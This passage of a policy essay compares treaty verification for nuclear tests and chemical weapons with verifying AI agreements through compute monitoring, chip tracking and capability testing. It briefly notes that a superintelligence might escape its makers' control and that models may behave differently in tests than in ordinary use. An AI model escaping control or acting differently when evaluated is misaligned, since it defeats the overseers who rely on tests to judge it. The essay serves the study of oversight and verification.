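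Gas samples could have settled the question in 2020, but they cannot now. The argon isotope that inspectors look for has a half-life of 35 days, so by February 2026 any produced in 2020 would have halved almost 60 times. Longer-lived debris would remain in the cavity, if there is one, but someone would have to drill into it. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and limits each to 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that area is about 36 kilometres wide, too small to include both places that Floyd named.

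Better analysis may still find more in the old recordings. Seismologists can search other data for the pattern recorded from a known event, which reveals signals that routine processing misses. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applied this method to the IMS data for the disputed day, and warns that the system's ordinary threshold is too high to catch weapon-sized explosions in cavities. Lawrence Livermore experts wrote in 2020 that records of past tests at known sites may let the IMS detect new tests there down to a few tens of tons or less. A test in a cavity or at a new place would match those records less well.

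The United States is also trying to improve the measurements. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to imitate a decoupled test, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the accusation against China. The results could narrow the range of decoupling factors for tunnels, which is the largest uncertainty in any estimate for Lop Nur. But the Nevada tunnel runs through volcanic tuff, which is softer than granite, so the results may apply only in part.

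## Chemical weapons: visible use and hidden production

A seismograph detected even the faint tremor near Lop Nur. A factory making nerve gas sends out no comparable signal, and outsiders may learn of it only when somebody uses the gas. In 1925 governments banned the use of gas in war but not its manufacture, and in 1993 they agreed to ban manufacture and storage as well. The question is whether a ban on visible use can hold while production and storage stay hidden.

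### A ban on use alone

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 forbids its parties from using gas or germ weapons against one another in war. It does not provide for inspectors or limit production or stockpiles.

The Geneva Protocol's drafters had reasons other than visibility for banning the use of chemical weapons but not their manufacture. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reports that the League of Nations had discussed limits on manufacture since 1920. A commission of military officers rejected them, arguing that peacetime limits would not prevent use in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. René Viviani, a French delegate, thought that a ban on use would fail without a ban on manufacture, but that gas manufacture would be even harder to stop than gun manufacture.

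In 1925, at a conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed banning exports of poison gas. Delegates objected that this would leave countries without a chemical industry defenceless against neighbours that could make their own. Nobody could separate war gases from ordinary industrial chemicals either, because factories used many of the same substances. A ban on use avoided both problems. Poland had germ weapons added to the ban. Its delegate argued, among other things, that an army could make them "with absolute secrecy", but the resulting Geneva Protocol did nothing about secret production.

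The Protocol works like a contract, so a party attacked with gas may respond with gas. Many governments explicitly reserved this right when they joined, and NTI concludes that the treaty became, in effect, a promise not to use such weapons first. A government that wanted to be able to retaliate had to make gas beforehand, so it still had a reason to keep producing gas under the treaty.

### Why armies in Europe held back

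Armies almost never used gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. The most common explanation is fear of retaliation. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by the historian Marion Girard Dorsey, reports that the Western Allies were prepared to use gas if the enemy used it first, and that the Axis governments knew the Allies had it. In May 1942, Winston Churchill publicly threatened to gas German cities if Germany gassed Soviet troops. This explanation depends on gas attacks being visible. Soldiers would have noticed an attack at once, only one side could have launched it, and each side knew the other had stocks.

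A German factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies learned about only in the last weeks of the war. Because it was secret, tabun could not deter the Allies, but Germany never used it in a surprise attack either. This may be partly because Otto Ambros, a chemist in charge of much of the production, reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make such agents too. The Allies could not, but the Germans had no way to check. Uncertainty about a rival's hidden weapons usually encourages governments to arm, but in this case it may also have discouraged an attack.

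Another explanation is that gas did not suit the German army. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II* (Legro, 2000) reports that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready to deliver when the war began. The army then won quickly without them, while raw materials ran short. If that was the main reason, Germany would have held back even if a breach had been undetectable, and the case is poor evidence for any kind of ban. The explanation fits 1940 better than 1944, when Germany was defending fixed positions. The American general Omar Bradley later wrote that his troops might have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach if Germany had used even a little gas there. By then, though, the Allies could have retaliated by air against almost any German city.

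Price and Tannenwald, as noted earlier, gave more weight to the stigma attached to gas. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, notes that people later used the wartime restraint, whatever its cause, as an argument for the ban. At a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq, a speaker remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons. The remark overlooked the extermination camps, where Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas and tried to keep the killings secret. If stigma restrained the German government at all, it did so only on the battlefield.

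Clear rules alone were not enough to ensure restraint. *Which norms matter* (Legro, 1997) compared the interwar rules on gas, submarine attacks against merchant ships and the bombing of cities. The submarine rules were at least as specific as the rule on gas, but they collapsed early in the Second World War. Legro attributed the difference to the habits of each country's armed forces. German naval officers had planned around submarines, while few officers on any side had planned around gas.

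The wars outside Europe support the retaliation explanation. Italy gassed Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol, and Japan used gas many times in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Shame may partly explain why Italy's defence ministry did not officially admit the Ethiopian gas attacks until 1996, but it did not prevent them.

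### Iraq's gas and the United Nations

Iraq repeated the Italian pattern in the 1980s. It began using mustard gas against Iranian troops on a large scale in 1983, and Iran had little or no gas to retaliate with. Both countries were parties to the Protocol. Iraq made its gas at a complex near Samarra that it described to foreign suppliers as a pesticide plant, and the Protocol did not forbid such a plant anyway.

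The UN confirmed the attacks quickly. In March 1984 the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists to Iran, which was eager to receive them. They examined patients, inspected unexploded bombs and took samples, which laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland analysed. Within two weeks they reported that mustard gas and tabun had been dropped on Iranian positions, but they did not say who was responsible. A second team named Iraq in March 1986, and the Security Council condemned Iraq that month, but only in a statement by its president.

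Iraq kept using gas through the end of the war in August 1988. In March of that year its aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, which Iranian troops had just entered, and killed about 3,000 to 5,000 people. The Council's next resolution condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq and called on both sides to refrain. After the ceasefire, Iraq gassed Kurdish villages in the north of the country. Pérez de Cuéllar asked to send investigators, but Iraq and Turkey, where many of the survivors had fled, both refused.

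The penalties were slight, with Western governments restricting sales of some chemical weapons ingredients from 1984. The United States publicly accused Iraq of using chemical weapons in March 1984, but restored diplomatic relations with it in November because it did not want Iran to win. In the notation used earlier, Iraq faced a p close to 1 and an r close to zero. The Western Allies could retaliate against Germany without anyone else's approval, whereas Iran depended for a response on governments that preferred Iraq.

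The episode did improve the system for investigations. In 1987 the UN gave the Secretary-General a standing mandate to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks, with the Protocol as its legal basis. The episode also persuaded many governments that they needed to control production.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention added

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. Its 193 parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. They may not even retaliate in kind, which removes the best excuse for keeping a stockpile.

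The negotiators also addressed the problem that had defeated the delegates of 1925. The convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, is legal for making plastics but not for filling shells. Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the convention also lists chemicals of concern in three schedules. Governments must declare old weapons, weapons factories and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts.

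The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations. Its inspectors watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. In a normal year, inspectors also visit roughly 240 of the about 5,000 civilian plants that they may inspect. At that rate they would visit an average plant about once every twenty years, although they visit the riskier ones more often.

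Routine visits cover only what governments have declared, so the negotiators added challenge inspections for everything else. Any party may demand a search of any place in the territory of another party, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the search only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival, and then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site. It may cover documents and equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. These two periods add up to five days, which is long enough to remove drums of nerve agent, but probably not every trace in drains, soil and ventilation ducts.

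### Two programmes that inspectors did not find

The Soviet Union began work in the 1970s on a family of nerve agents now known as Novichok. Some versions were binary, so soldiers would mix two less toxic ingredients shortly before use, and a plant making the ingredients could pass for a pesticide plant. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the main institute in Moscow, checked whether traces were escaping into the air or water, where foreign spies might find them. He described the programme in the Russian press in 1991 and 1992. The authorities jailed him for revealing state secrets, which lent his account some support, but dropped the case in 1994.

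Mirzayanov's main article appeared in September 1992, the month negotiators in Geneva completed the convention's text. Their lists of chemicals did not include the Novichok agents, although the convention's general ban on toxic chemicals intended as weapons covered them. Russia joined in 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of other agents, but never declared Novichok. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Other governments had by then known of Mirzayanov's allegation for 25 years. In a 2009 cable that was later leaked, the United States told its diplomats not to bring up a book in which he had published the formulas. The OPCW's members added the agents to the lists only after Novichok poisoned people in England.

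Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, hid its chemical weapons work from the government. In 1993 it began building a sarin plant in a village near Mount Fuji, using front companies to buy ingredients. The plant never worked as intended, but the cult's chemists made smaller batches in a laboratory. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people within days. The police at first suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims.

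The production also left traces. In July 1994 villagers near the plant complained of a foul smell, and in November a police laboratory found a breakdown product of sarin in the soil. After a newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995, the cult destroyed most of its sarin and disguised the plant as a place of worship. The police planned a large raid for 22 March, but on 20 March cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital.

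Japan had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, and Japanese law did not specifically forbid making sarin until April 1995. Membership would have required Japan to make production a crime, which might have brought the raid forward. Routine inspections would not have helped, because the cult would have been very unlikely to declare its plant.

Scale mattered greatly in these cases. An army that wants to use nerve agent on a battlefield needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes, along with factories, bulk purchases and filled shells. The cult's attackers carried only a few litres of impure sarin into the subway, and an assassin needs far less. The convention has been much better at eliminating arsenals than at preventing small batches, though even arsenals can go undeclared. In Syria, information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 sites may have been involved beyond the 26 the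 former government declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect, despite many accusations of violations. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

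Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. A request has to identify a site, which may reveal how the accuser learned of it. If the accused government cleans the site in time, inspectors may find nothing and appear to clear a guilty party. The accused government may also demand an inspection in return, and few defence ministries want foreign inspectors in their laboratories. Governments could accept these risks more easily if a positive finding reliably led to penalties, but the Iraqi case gives little reason to expect that. The first request will also look more hostile the longer governments go without making one.

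A procedure that nobody uses may still deter cheating, because a government cannot be sure it will stay unused. Some governments may have decided against building a secret plant for that reason, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. But the longer the procedure goes unused, the less a government will expect to face it.

### Attacks whose authors are in dispute

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury, in southern England. British scientists identified a Novichok agent within days, and OPCW laboratories confirmed their finding in April. Neither could tell from the chemistry who had made it, as the head of the British laboratory said publicly. Russia had never declared a stock, so investigators had no official Russian sample to compare, and this secrecy made the attack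 harder to attribute.

Britain based its case against Russia on other evidence. Security cameras had filmed two men near Skripal's house, border records gave the names on their passports, and police found traces of the agent in their hotel room. Prosecutors charged the two men in September 2018. By then Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, had died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. More than 20 countries had trusted British intelligence enough to expel Russian officials in March, before the OPCW reported. Russia still denies responsibility, though a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack.

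Use can also stay hidden when the attacker controls the victim. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in an Arctic prison in February 2024, and Russian authorities attributed his death to natural causes. Britain has since said that Russia very probably poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin found in some frogs (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

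Very few of the many breaches alleged in the war in Ukraine have been attributed to a perpetrator. Ukraine says Russian forces have used munitions containing tear gas or other toxic chemicals in more than 14,000 cases since 2022. Police may use CS, a common tear gas, on rioters, but the convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Identifying the chemical as CS therefore does not prove a breach, though finding it in a trench comes close to proving one.

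The best-documented case dates from 20 September 2024, when a grenade landed on a Ukrainian border guard position near the village of Illinka. Ukraine collected samples and asked for help (OPCW, 2024). Two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and the soil. The OPCW stressed that it had not tried to establish where the chemical came from (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024).

Two more years passed before Ukraine published an attribution, in November 2026. Investigators relied on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping the grenade (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). They also traced this type of grenade from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to units at the front (UNN, *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*). OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation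 had followed OPCW standards, which is weaker than endorsing its conclusion.

Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). He also accused Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent, as AiF's *Россия регулярно передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов* reported. The objection to the video is partly reasonable, since anyone can post one. It does not explain the grenade, but Ukraine collected that too, so a determined doubter could question whether the samples came from where Ukraine said.

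On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of*. They did not ask for a challenge inspection. Ukraine says it knows where the grenades come from, but an inspection that found CS at a factory there would prove little, because a factory may make CS for the police.

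Investigators do best where the accuser controls the scene. Iran invited specialists to its hospitals, British police could search the hotel, and Ukraine controlled the trench. Iraq's Kurds had nobody who could let investigators in. Sudan is accused of using chemical weapons in its civil war, and Britain has asked the Sudanese government to finish investigating itself, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. War on the Rocks contrasted the OPCW's passivity over Sudan with its quick response to the Skripal case.

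### Use and preparation in rules for AI

Several proposed rules for AI, like the Geneva Protocol, forbid an act in the world. One is the principle that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody could miss a nuclear strike, but the explosion would be the same whether an officer or a program had chosen the target. To find out which, investigators would need the launching government's records and officers, and that government would control both, as Iraq controlled the Kurdish villages. It might blame software for a strike that its leaders had ordered, or invent a human order to hide that it had lost control of its weapons.

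Fear of retaliation would add little deterrence against delegating launch decisions to software. A country under nuclear attack would presumably respond the same way whether a person or software ordered the launch, so leaders would face no extra penalty for delegating the decision. The threat of retaliation also does not prevent a launch that no leader intended, which is the main danger of delegation. The rule therefore has to apply to the hidden step of connecting the software to the command system.

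A ban on AI-run attacks against power grids is more like the Protocol, because the victim would have the damaged computers, much as Ukraine had the grenade. The victim might not be able to show that an AI system ran the attack, but it could treat the attack as a breach of a wider ban on sabotage by people or AI systems.

For superintelligence, a ban on use alone would come too late. Gas harmed no enemy while it stayed in depots, and the first gas attack did not decide a war, so the victim could still retaliate. Those who want to prohibit superintelligence fear that it could escape its makers' control as soon as they built it, without anyone deciding to use it, so the ban has to cover development. Whether outsiders could enforce such a ban depends largely on whether development needs something the size of a nerve-gas factory or could fit in a laboratory like the one where Aum's chemists made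 their first batches.

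## How much AI computing can be hidden

Training the most advanced AI models now takes a much larger facility than a nerve-gas factory. One site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, has the computing capacity of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The largest sites use as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that builders take them from empty land to operation in under two years.

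Analysts can follow this construction from public sources. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and checks its findings against building permits. It now covers 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment alone. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells similar analysis to companies, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

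The chips also come from very few suppliers, while chemical inspectors have far more plants to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center and, in the worst case, halt production. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing.

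### What outsiders can find

Smaller sites are much harder to find. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what size each method of finding a site stops working. They divided enforcement by governments into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because it is the only task that becomes impossible, rather than just more expensive, as sites get smaller.

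Their main evidence on satellites is a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. It recognised every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed the four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are a small sample, but cooling equipment would explain a limit near 10 megawatts on what can be hidden. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 chips normally uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, and the container looks ordinary from outside.

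Electricity records have a similar limit, since they can reveal a large load but not what it is for. A power company can notice a steady draw of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power in the same way. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and most data centers do not specialise in AI. About 100 chips draw 0.1 megawatts, and the United States alone has millions of customers with comparable loads.

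All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They add that the 10,000 figure depends on one open study. Clymer's result shows that detection is possible at that size, not that smaller sites are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public images. The analysis also leaves out gaming chips, ordinary processors, and the legal and commercial obstacles that might stop governments from using these methods. Their evidence includes no trial in which one team hid a site and another searched for it, whereas even the decoupling debate had two nuclear experiments to draw on.

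*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and many common faults have to be repaired by hand. Thermal satellites would probably miss a running site, and acoustic sensors would detect it only at short range. Monitors would have a better chance of finding the site during construction or repair, because few shipyards can build the pressure vessels and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. The paper concludes that a state trying to cheat would be more likely to hide sites on land, where the 10-megawatt limit applies.

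### Counting chips instead of buildings

Monitors could also start from the number of chips made and try to trace them. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

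The bound is weaker than it looks, because knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell us where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch had located held only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same percentage for 13 American sites, but as a share of the world's computing capacity, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 15 million. Epoch's coverage has grown a great deal since, so 15% probably understates what it can find today. Abilene and three other sites on its current list have 3.4 million H100-equivalents between them.

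The tracing also relies on estimates. Epoch AI divides the chips among owners using analysts' research, company statements and financial disclosures, and puts the remainder under "Other". Nobody has followed individual chips by serial number. A 5% error in the 15.7 million would be about 800,000 chips, nearly as many as the supposed upper bound. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is 900,000 chips wide, nine times the size of a 100,000-chip cluster.

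Unlike satellite detection, chip counting gets no harder as sites get smaller. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend it as the main method for this reason. They also point out that inspectors searching for data centers would have to look at many buildings with no AI chips, including some that handle government secrets. If monitors could follow every chip made after an agreement began, a violator would have to rely on chips hidden beforehand, which would wear out and could not be replaced.

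### Where proposed agreements put the limit

The main question in the dispute over the test ban was whether monitors would notice any explosion large enough to matter. The National Research Council thought they would, at least for new strategic weapons. In a compute agreement, the size of a training run takes the place of explosive yield.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues' limit is 10^24 FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would ban runs above 10^25. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would both ban runs above 10^27 and require a licence above 10^25.

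The table estimates the site needed to reach each limit in 90 days, so that the limits can be compared with what satellites can see. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, or about 7.8 × 10^21 in 90 days. The table uses this rate and assumes about one kilowatt per chip. A longer run would need fewer chips.

| Limit (FLOP) | Who would apply it | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | What is visible from outside |
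|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues (ban) | 130 | 0.13 megawatts | Nothing distinctive |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues (ban); Aguirre, Miotti and colleagues (licence) | 1,300 | 1.3 megawatts | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10^27 | Aguirre, Miotti and colleagues (ban) | 130,000 | 130 megawatts | A site 13 times the size that satellites reliably find |

Satellites can therefore easily police the highest limits, as long as the whole run takes place at one site. The lowest limit is far too low for them to police, because a run of that size needs a site only about one-eightieth the size of those Clymer's program could recognise.

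Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be the worse mistake. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, each took four or five times as much compute as the limit would allow. Scher and colleagues do not expect satellites to catch most breaches. They rate satellite images as somewhat useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents and useless for clusters of 100, where other governments would depend more on sales records, informants and watching the black market. Countries would have to register every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They would have two years to find the remaining clusters of more than 16.

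A government that wanted a limit it could check by satellite would choose 10^27. Whether that limit would also stop everything dangerous changes from year to year.

### Why the limit has to fall

The compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls as researchers find better methods, whereas the physics that determines how large a test a new warhead needs stays the same. Scher and colleagues' figure of a threefold reduction each year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The plausible range was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 1.8 and 5.3 times.

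If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, it takes

t = ln 10 / ln a

years to fall tenfold. With a = 3, t is about 2.1 years. Suppose an agreement banned training above 10^27 FLOP in 2027. To go on forbidding the same ability, governments would have to lower the limit to 10^26 in early 2029 and to 10^25 in 2031. The 90-day site would shrink from 130,000 H100s to 13,000, close to the smallest size that satellites reliably find, and then to 1,300. At the slow end of Ho's range each tenfold fall would take nearly four years, and at the fast end less than a year and a half.

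The estimate has clear weaknesses. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict the next word in a text, which may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities. Their data end in 2023, and developers have since improved models a great deal by training them further after the main run and letting them reason for longer before answering. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, and another advance like it could make a limit obsolete with little warning. Scher and Thiergart add that progress might speed up if AI systems took over more of the research.

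Better chips could make a hidden site more dangerous. Clymer's limit is a limit on power, and new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. A 10-megawatt site could therefore hold more computing every year, while a dangerous run would need only a third as much as the year before. The margin between them would shrink by a factor of about 4.8 a year, so a tenfold margin would close in about a year and a half. This assumes the site keeps receiving new chips, which successful chip tracking would prevent. But old chips would also become more dangerous as algorithms improved. After four years of threefold annual progress, 1,000 chips that inspectors had missed could do what 81,000 could do at the start.

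Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Google trained its early Gemini models across more than one data center. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected developers to do this on a larger scale, and gave the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, which is below the size that Clymer's program could recognise. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

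Splitting a run across 20 sites gives monitors more chances to find it. If they had a 5% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. But a site with 5,000 chips would be weak evidence of a 100,000-chip run, because many companies own that many chips for ordinary reasons. The site might still breach Scher and colleagues' limit on clusters outside monitored facilities. A lower limit on undeclared chips makes a discovery easier to act on, but it also means monitors must find smaller sites, which are harder to detect.

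Arguably, the limit need not fall so quickly. Developers with the most computing also benefit from better algorithms, so they tend to stay ahead of a small project that uses the same methods. If the danger comes from having the world's most capable model, a hidden site of 1,000 chips may never matter. This argument is strongest when no developer has agreed to stop. An agreement that held the leading developers to 10^24 FLOP would stop the frontier from moving, and a modest hidden project could then pass it. The argument also fails for abilities that are dangerous no matter who else has them, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

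### Checks that do not rely on finding the building

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful, partly because they do not rely on finding every building. They propose six layers of checking, with satellite images as a supplement. Security features inside the chips could record or restrict what the chips do. Devices on the network could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use to help inspectors check the operator's declared work. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

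Together, the checks have to show that declared work is what the operator claims, that it follows the rules, that declared sites do no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat would evade whichever requirement was easiest to get around. If monitors had a 90% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of breach but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the system would deter cheating about as well as one with a 30% chance of catching any breach.

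Built-in security features could also make hidden chips useless to a cheat, even if inspectors never found them, if new chips worked only with current permission. But such features are not yet secure enough to withstand a government, and many existing chips might need replacing. Monitoring devices outside the chips would be easier to add, but close monitoring might take one for almost every chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think all these measures need substantial research before governments could rely on them.

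The layers that rely on people could start sooner. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so large training projects have had many potential informants. Smaller sites would reduce those numbers. So would more automated research, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. They also designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, or about 10^25 FLOP or more, which is above the 10^24 limit.

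Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could enforce a fixed limit on compute or ability indefinitely. They see checking as a way to give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build those models. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary, so they depend on research restrictions to slow improvements in algorithms. If those restrictions failed, the chip limits would have to fall towards the level of home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor.

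## Whether a breach inside an AI model can be detected

A limit on chips is an indirect way to limit what the finished model can do, which is what its supporters really fear. Several of the proposed rules would restrict those abilities directly, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves without permission or help someone make a biological weapon. Even if inspectors had found every data center and the owner had handed over the model, the inspectors would still have to work out whether it broke the rule.

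### Why nobody can read the answer off the weights

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To produce text, a computer multiplies the input by these weights, layer after layer. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly until the model predicts text well, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. Each ability is spread across a great many weights, which usually contribute to many other abilities too, so an inspector could not look up a model's knowledge of virology in any one place in the file.

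Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside an AI model do. They often record the activity inside a model as it processes text, then train a second, simpler network to break that activity down into patterns that people can name. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found millions of such patterns in one model, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, which is good evidence that they had identified it correctly. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how such patterns combine to produce an answer. They reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours of work.

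Interpretability is better at finding evidence that a model represents a subject than at ruling it out. A pattern inside a model that responds to nerve agents is evidence that the model represents them, but not that it could help anyone make them. A search that finds no such pattern may have missed it.

OpenAI uses a related technique in its products. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable released model, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for patterns that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. When they find one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content itself, so the internal signal prompts a closer look but is not treated as proof. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ. An inspector would also have to train new classifiers for every model,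 using examples of the forbidden behaviour, and then persuade the other side that they worked.

### What a test can establish

Evaluators cannot read the weights, so they test what the model does. They write tasks that stand for the ability they fear, run the model on them and compare its score with a threshold. One of OpenAI's tests for biological weapons uses 322 questions from the nonprofit SecureBio about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score that the best fifth of the virologists reached, and Astra scored 56%.

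Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and on a test a refusal looks like a wrong answer. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory work, below the threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. An inspector who used the first figure would have judged the model to be below the threshold. Testers can avoid the problem by using a version of the model that does not refuse, but if the model's weights are secret, they have to get that version from the developer.

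The system card describes test results as a "lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might bring out more. Suppose a model succeeds at a forbidden task once in a hundred attempts. Evaluators who try 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once. After 100 straight failures, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3%, and only for attempts like their own. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes a clean result even less reliable.

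The National Research Council could estimate how large a nuclear test could be and still have a 90% chance of going undetected by seismic stations. No one can make the equivalent estimate for a test of an AI model's capabilities, because no one knows how much more capability a better testing method would reveal.

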